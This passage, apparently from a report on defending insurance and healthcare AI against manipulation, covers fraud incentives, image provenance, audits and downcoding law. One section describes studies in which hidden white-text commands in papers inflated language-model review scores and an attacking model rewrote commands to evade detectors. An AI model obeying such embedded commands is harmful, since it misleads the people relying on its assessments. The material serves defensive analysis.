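The assessment starts with a list of who gains from each kind of error. A model can wrongly approve a claim or wrongly refuse one, and different people profit from each mistake. The list should include the organisation that runs the model, because an insurer saves money whenever its model wrongly refuses a claim.

The team then records who creates each of the model's inputs and who could change it before it reaches the model. Some inputs look safer than they are. For example, an insurer keeps a patient's past diagnoses in its own files, but it got them from the practices that treated her.

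For each input, the team estimates the easiest way to falsify it, counting the money, time and skill required and any income the insider would give up. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on this total is enough, because a system that withstands people who can falsify the input easily will also withstand those who find it harder. The estimate should assume current tools, since a chatbot can now write a plausible page of clinical notes in seconds.

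Finally, the team asks what would expose a false claim. The best evidence is a record that the insider neither writes nor pays for, and that would look different if the claim were false. If no such record exists, a more accurate model will not solve the problem. The organisation has to create such a record or reduce the reward for lying.

These answers give a rough estimate of an insider's profit, which the team can put into the break-even formula from the game theory section to decide how often to audit. Prices and tools change, so the team should repeat the exercise regularly.

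### Mole removals approved from photographs

Suppose an insurer pays dermatologists $200 to remove a suspicious mole and nothing to remove one for cosmetic reasons. (All figures in this case are invented.) The dermatologist uploads a close-up photograph and a short note, and a model decides whether the mole is suspicious enough for the insurer to pay.

| Who gains | Error they want | What they control | Cheapest way to get it | What could expose it |
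|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist paid per removal | Approval for a harmless mole | Photograph, note, choice of patients | A picture of another mole, or an exaggerated note | Laboratory reports on the removed tissue, number of removals |
| Patient who dislikes a mole | Approval for a harmless mole | Account of the symptoms | Saying that the mole has grown or bled | Earlier photographs |
| Maker of the clinic's camera software | More approvals for its customers | Choice and processing of images | Selecting the most alarming picture | Approval rates compared across products |
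| Insurer | Refusal for a suspicious mole | The model and its threshold | Raising the threshold | Melanomas later found in patients it refused |

The table omits altering pixels because there is a cheaper way to cause each of these errors. If a needless removal leaves the dermatologist $150 after expenses, a $20,000 tool for altering images would pay for itself after 134 removals, while a photograph of another patient's mole costs nothing. The insurer should therefore block the cheap methods first but expect some dermatologists to move on to harder ones, as Finlayson and colleagues predicted.

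The most useful outside record is the pathology report after the operation. Dermatologists normally send the tissue from a suspicious mole to a pathologist, who examines it under a microscope. One harmless result proves nothing, because careful doctors remove many moles that turn out to be harmless. But if similar dermatologists find melanoma in 5% of removals, a doctor with 500 removals should have found about 25 cases, and one who found only two would need to explain the difference.

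The worst mistake the model could make is to refuse payment for removing a melanoma. The insurer can protect honest patients from this by letting the model approve requests but sending all others to a human dermatologist. Nobody then examines the approved requests, so the insurer needs a separate way to find false approvals.

### Fingerprints and provenance records

Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an image when the camera takes it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing one pixel produces a completely different string. An investigator could therefore compare the stored hash with the hash of the file the model received to see whether the image had been changed. They suggested extending the rules that govern American clinical laboratories to cover such measures, but they did not test the idea.

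The comparison is useful only if the practice cannot replace the stored hash. A dermatologist who edits the photograph before calculating the hash will get a perfect match. To prevent this, the camera would have to send the hash to an outside store before anyone could edit the picture. Calculating a hash takes little computing power, but equipping every clinic with suitable cameras and secure storage would be expensive. Honest clinics would also produce mismatches, because software that shrinks or compresses a picture changes its hash. After a mismatch, the insurer should ask for the original file before it accuses anyone.

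A fingerprint only shows whether a file has changed, so it cannot detect an image that was misleading when it was taken. If a dermatologist photographs the wrong patient's mole, the hashes will still match. Every X-ray from the Wisconsin dentist who broke his patients' teeth would have passed this test. Similarly, a hash can show that nobody has edited a note since the doctor signed it, but not that the examination it describes took place.

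A provenance record adds a history to the fingerprint, including which device took the picture, when, and how software later changed it. If the record lists harmless cropping, the clinic avoids a false alarm. If it also counts the pictures taken at each visit, it can reveal a dermatologist who takes 30 photographs and submits the only one that looks dangerous. But the record is only as reliable as the device that produces it, and it won't flag an unaltered photograph of a misleading scene.

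*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for a public agency to record how it handles grant applications when a language model helps assess them. The agency stores a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text. The model then runs in a protected part of the processor, which signs a statement listing the model, scoring guide, text and result. An outside auditor could check that the agency used the model it had declared and did not change the score afterwards.

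An insurer could use the same design to prove that it had not tampered with a patient's images. This would address the earlier hypothetical in which an insurer altered eye scans to avoid paying for surgery. Bicakci stresses that the proof would not show whether the model was accurate or fair. The auditor also needs a trustworthy list of approved models. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep that list, since an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. The design is untested, and its running costs are unknown.

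### Comparing new images with old ones

As described in the section on imaging attacks, a borrowed picture of a new patient can pass both a duplicate search and a comparison with the patient's own earlier pictures.

Searching a large archive also produces false matches. Suppose the comparison software wrongly matches two different moles once in a million comparisons, and the insurer has a million pictures on file. A new, honest photograph then has about a 63% chance of at least one false match. Searching only for exact copies avoids nearly all false matches, but a fraudster can defeat that search by cropping the picture. Checking a photograph against only the patient's own earlier ones takes few comparisons, so it produces far fewer errors. The insurer can reserve the wider search for claims it already has reason to investigate.

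Keeping a million close-up pictures of patients' skin also creates a privacy risk for people who have done nothing wrong. The insurer should decide before launch how long it needs to keep the pictures.

### Reducing documents to visible text

An insurer can keep hidden text from its model by turning each page into an image and giving the model only what is visible. Zhou and colleagues note that the white text in their peer-review experiments would not appear in such an image. Bicakci's design similarly strips out comments, hidden layers and other invisible material, and records anything suspicious it removes so that an auditor can examine it.

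Comparing a document's extracted text with pictures of its pages, then removing any hidden text, is one of the cheaper defences. In the résumé study, the comparison would have cost about 1.4 cents per résumé, far less than the value of most insurance claims. An honest user whose template contains a hidden line by accident loses little if the insurer removes the line without treating it as fraud. But the method cannot remove a false statement in ordinary type, and it may leave in a command that is small but still legible.

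Asking a model to detect commands is less dependable. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek look for manipulation before it scored 100 papers, and it detected 99 of the original commands. The average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 the papers had received without a command. But 17 papers ended up more than 1.5 points below their original ratings, so looking for manipulation made the model too harsh in some cases. The researchers fixed this by having one step find and delete the command and another score the cleaned paper. That version detected 97 commands, and no paper's rating fell that far.

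The researchers then told an attacking model to write commands that would avoid detection. The combined detector found only 24 of 100, and the average rating rose to 8.11. An insurer that tests a detector only on known commands will therefore overestimate how well it works. Removing invisible text is safer because it does not depend on recognising the wording.

### What adversarial training costs

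Adversarial training means attacking a model with altered examples during its development and teaching it the right answers to them. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues tried this on a credit-card fraud detector. They used about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent.

The researchers interviewed fraud specialists and gave each possible change a cost on a scale that ran up to 100. Faking a location cost 4, and switching to a completely different card cost 49. A search program then looked for affordable changes that lowered a fraudulent payment's risk score. After each change, it updated the figures the detector derived from earlier payments, such as the number of payments on the card that day. The researchers added the disguised frauds to the training data and repeated the process.

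Moderately strong attacks reduced the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and adversarial training prevented most of that loss. But the adversarially trained models did 4% to 7% worse when nobody attacked. The ordinary detector caught 58% of frauds at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments. If adversarial training lowered that rate by 7%, the detector would catch about 54% of ordinary frauds.

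Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters disguise their payments. Suppose the ordinary model loses 30% of its performance on disguised frauds and the trained model loses 7% on everything. Training then improves overall performance only if more than about 23% of frauds are disguised. If the trained model loses only 4%, the threshold falls to about 13%. These estimates are rough because they assume that attacks don't further reduce the trained model's performance.

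The results came from simulated card thieves, who had access to the detector's risk scores. A biller faces different constraints, since she would find it much harder to invent a laboratory result held by someone else than to add a sentence to her own note. Estimates of these difficulties matter because the models trained against the most powerful attacks were not always the best at resisting smaller ones. Kireev and colleagues also found that a defence that treats every fraud as equally valuable can become weaker against people who pursue the largest payments. An insurer should therefore concentrate the training on the claims with the most money at stake.

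Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 that general defences reduced accuracy noticeably. For the mole insurer, some of the extra errors would be melanomas that the model classifies as harmless. Sending those requests to a dermatologist limits the danger but adds to the dermatologist's workload and makes patients wait.

### Costly features and limited feedback

A model is harder to fool if it relies on information that is expensive to fake, such as the number of mole removals per 100 patients. A dermatologist can lower that number only by operating less and earning less, or by billing some operations under a colleague's name. But a clinic that treats people with a family history of melanoma will have a high number for good reason, so the insurer should use the number to choose whom to check and use other evidence to decide about each mole.

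Limiting feedback makes it harder to learn a model's weaknesses by trial and error. In the peer-review experiments, one hidden command had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro at first. After an attacking model saw one review and rewrote the command, the best rating for each paper averaged 9.18 out of ten, compared with 7.03 for the unaltered papers. An insurer that returned an exact risk score after every submission would help a dishonest biller in a similar way.

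Withholding the score has limited value if the insider can practise on another model. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini's reviews to improve their commands, and those commands raised DeepSeek's average rating by 2.78 points and GPT-5's by 1.04. The commands that avoided DeepSeek's detector needed no feedback.

Honest users also need some feedback. A patient should learn that her photograph was too blurred to assess, and a doctor should learn which evidence is missing from a request. The insurer can explain this without giving a numerical score. It can also keep every version of a resubmitted request and send the case to a human reviewer after the second or third attempt. The reviewer can then help a patient with a poor camera or investigate a user who seems to be testing the model.

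### Random audits and outside evidence

An insurer that audits only the claims its model flags learns nothing about frauds that get low fraud scores. The mole insurer should therefore audit a random sample of the claims it has paid, including those with the lowest scores. Suppose it approves 40,000 removals a year, audits 600 at random and finds 12 plainly unjustified. Its best estimate is that 2% of approvals, or about 800, were unjustified. With a sample of that size, the true figure could reasonably lie between about 400 and 1,400.

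At $100 per audit, the sample would cost $60,000. That is a large share of the $160,000 the insurer probably lost to unjustified removals, so it should not audit many more claims just to recover money. The sample is still valuable as a test of the model, and the risk of an audit may deter some dermatologists. The insurer can limit the burden on honest practices by collecting the evidence from the laboratory and asking the practice for records only if something looks wrong.

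The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat is a good reason to have someone other than the practice choose and pay the checker. A pathologist employed by the dermatologist's practice would be a poor choice. Even an independent laboratory gets its tissue from the dermatologist, but a dishonest doctor would need real melanomas to fake a normal melanoma rate.

Payers can also check whether patients received the treatment their diagnosis codes imply, as the Blue Cross researchers did with anaemia and blood transfusions. This requires no new data because the payer already has the claims for both. But if a hospital learns that a code without treatment triggers an audit, it can order a cheap treatment for patients who don't need it. A payer should therefore use several measures, including some, such as laboratory results, that ordering more treatment will not change.

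Dai and colleagues suggest random comparisons of recordings with signed notes, which could also serve as audits of AI scribes. A reviewer would still miss a silent physical examination, and a doctor who knew about the audits could mention extra conditions aloud to get them on the recording. Recordings are also more private than notes. Dai and colleagues recommend telling patients plainly that an AI assistant records the visit and that the clinician controls the note. A clinic that keeps recordings for audits should tell patients that too.

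### People who can say no

Bicakci leaves the final decision on a grant to a human panel, which records its disagreements with the model. Naming a responsible person gives an applicant someone to appeal to and makes it harder for an organisation to blame its software. But that person's approval is weak protection if they have no time to examine the case. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each.

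The organisation can test its reviewers by adding a few old cases with known errors to their queue. It can also check its log of disagreements for reviewers who never disagree with the model. Someone who has accepted the model's answer 5,000 times in a row may be working with an excellent model, but has more likely stopped checking.

How reviewers are paid matters as much as how much time they have. Bonuses for added diagnoses, like those alleged at Kaiser, encourage reviewers to approve them, and an insurer that rewards its reviewers for refusing claims biases them toward refusal.

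### Medicare's payment corrections

A payer that cannot tell who has exaggerated can reduce payments to everyone. Medicare does this when it cuts private plans' risk scores by 5.9%. The cut is easy to apply and hard to avoid, but it takes the same share from careful and aggressive insurers. On the 2024 figures given earlier, even after the cut, Medicare pays the most cautious large insurer as if its members were 13% less sick than they would appear in traditional Medicare's records, and the most aggressive as if its members were 13% sicker.

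The cut also does little to discourage further exaggeration, because a diagnosis that would have added $1,000 still adds $941. A separate correction for each insurer would be fairer to those that code cautiously, but it could penalize an insurer whose members really were sicker.

Dai and colleagues expect a similar problem if insurers lower doctors' fees to offset the effect of AI scribes. Suppose four-fifths of practices adopt a scribe, their bills rise by 5%, and the insurer cuts all fees enough to return total spending to its previous level. Practices with a scribe end up about 1% ahead, and those without one lose nearly 4%. Dai and colleagues worry that small practices and clinics serving poor patients will adopt scribes late. The fee cut would then take money from practices that had not changed their billing and push them to buy the same tools.

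Diagnosis audits, which check a sample of a plan's diagnoses against medical records, are more selective. How well they deter upcoding depends on how the auditor uses the errors it finds. If 20 of 200 sampled diagnoses are unsupported and each was worth $3,000, recovering only those payments costs the plan $60,000, which would hardly deter a large insurer. If the plan submitted 100,000 such diagnoses and the auditor applies the same error rate to all of them, the plan owes $30 million. That would deter a large insurer, but it also makes the quality of the sample and the fairness of each judgement much more important.

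Dai and colleagues also recommend adjusting the risk formula so that payments follow patients' actual needs. Medicare has taken a step of this kind by giving three levels of diabetes the same payment weight, but plans with many severely diabetic members may receive too little as a result.

### Cigna's automatic downcoding

Downcoding means paying a claim at a lower level than the one billed. On October 1, 2025, the insurer Cigna introduced a policy that pays some level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower. It covers consultations and visits by new and returning patients. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, explains that Cigna targets doctors who it believes consistently bill high levels for visits that do not appear complex from the main diagnosis and other claim details. Cigna's examples of such diagnoses include earache and sore throat.

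Cigna identifies these doctors from 12 months of claims, according to *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025). The company expected the policy to affect fewer than 3% of doctors who bill the higher levels. The policy exempts children under one, some transplants and other complex conditions, and claims from behavioural health providers, according to *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans* (Becker's).

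A doctor can appeal against each reduction by sending supporting records, which Cigna at first accepted only by fax. After five reductions, the doctor can also ask to leave the programme. Cigna then reviews some of the doctor's past claims and grants the request if at least 80% of the reduced claims were billed correctly. It still checks the doctor's billing from time to time.

The policy helps defend against AI scribes because the longer notes they can produce do not change the main diagnosis or the doctor's billing history. But the practice also chooses the diagnosis, and a biller can list a more serious condition first. A policy meant to prevent exaggerated visit levels may therefore encourage exaggerated diagnoses.

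Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, has introduced similar reviews, according to Dai and colleagues.

### Accurate billers who lose money

The American Academy of Family Physicians objects that the main diagnosis cannot show how complex a visit was. A patient may come in with a sore throat and also need help with diabetes, depression and a new medicine. An insurer can judge the doctor's time or decision making only from the medical record. The American Medical Association (2025) made a similar complaint in a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy. Gale (2025) reported in *Cigna Intends to Unilaterally Downcode E/M Claims* that some physicians' groups went further and called the policy illegal.

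Cigna replies that the policy protects customers from improper bills and does not lead to more denials, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The American Hospital Association calls such reductions partial denials and says that insurers often make them without reading the records. It considers this part of a double standard in how insurers judge how sick their members are. Cigna told the Texas Medical Association that it would review each claim individually. This only partly answers the complaint, because a reviewer can examine a claim without seeing the doctor's note.

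Under the 80% rule, a doctor who bills mostly accurately can still lose money. Suppose Cigna reduces 100 of her claims by $40 each, and 79 of those claims were billed correctly. She falls short of 80%, so she stays in the programme even though most of the reductions were wrong. Unless she appeals, Cigna keeps $4,000, including $3,160 she had properly earned.

Appeals may not correct this. In *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, Hardy (2026) puts the usual loss at $15 to $75 per claim and says an appeal often costs more than it could recover. Some insurers record the reduction as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice may not notice it. Hardy is a partner at a firm that advises on such matters, but the arithmetic is persuasive. If an appeal takes $60 of staff time and would recover $40, even a doctor who is certain to win has no immediate financial reason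 to file it.

A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the reductions were right. The hospital association's statement that insurers often reverse reductions on appeal is not much better evidence, since practices probably appeal their strongest cases and the association gives no rate. An insurer could settle the question by having independent coders read the records for a random sample of all reduced claims, appealed or not. It should publish how often the coders disagreed with the reductions, with separate results for small practices and for doctors with many chronically ill patients.

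The insurer also needs a reason to avoid mistakes. If it loses an appeal and pays only what it already owed, it is in the same position as a biller who is caught upcoding and just repays the money. A penalty for wrongful reductions would provide that reason, and paying the practice's costs would make small appeals worth filing.

Dai and colleagues propose making the criteria for downcoding transparent and open to appeal, and aiming audits at unjustified bills without penalizing doctors for complete notes. An insurer can tell a doctor why it reduced her claim and what evidence would reverse the decision, without publishing how it selects doctors for review.

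### New limits in state law

California regulators questioned Cigna's policy before it took effect, and Cigna held it back from the health maintenance organisation (HMO) plans they oversee. Cigna then agreed to pause the policy for 30 days from November 9, 2025 for some of its other California plans, BenefitsPRO reported. A California bill to restrict downcoding stalled in committee on May 14, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2431* (2026).

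Other states have passed laws, including Indiana, whose law took effect on July 1, 2026. A health plan there may no longer downcode a claim based solely on an automated tool, including AI, without reviewing the patient's medical record (Physicians Practice, *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back*, 2026). The plan must also notify the doctor of the reduction (AMA, *March 27, 2026*, 2026).

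The Indiana law that restricts insurers also prohibits providers from using an automated tool to submit a claim without a review, according to LegiList's *Payment of health claims* (2026). It would make little sense to require a person to check the insurer's model while letting the hospital's model bill unchecked.

Illinois has passed a law that is stricter in some respects, but it does not apply until January 1, 2028, according to HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568*, a person must make or review every downcoding decision and follow the AMA's coding guidelines. An insurer may not reduce a claim solely because of its diagnosis codes, and it must label the reduction clearly and give specific reasons. The person must consider the information the doctor included with the claim, which could be less than the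 full medical record. Indiana requires someone to review the full record when an automated tool is the only basis for a reduction.

Maryland has also enacted restrictions on downcoding. BillTracker's *Maryland Medical Assistance Program and Health Insurance* (2026) describes limits on when insurers may downcode and procedures they must follow.

The AMA has written a model bill for states that want similar rules. In a drafting note, the AMA (2025) suggests that states could require insurers to consider extra records without making the doctor file a formal appeal. An honest practice disputing $40 may benefit more from that than from the right to file an appeal that costs $60.
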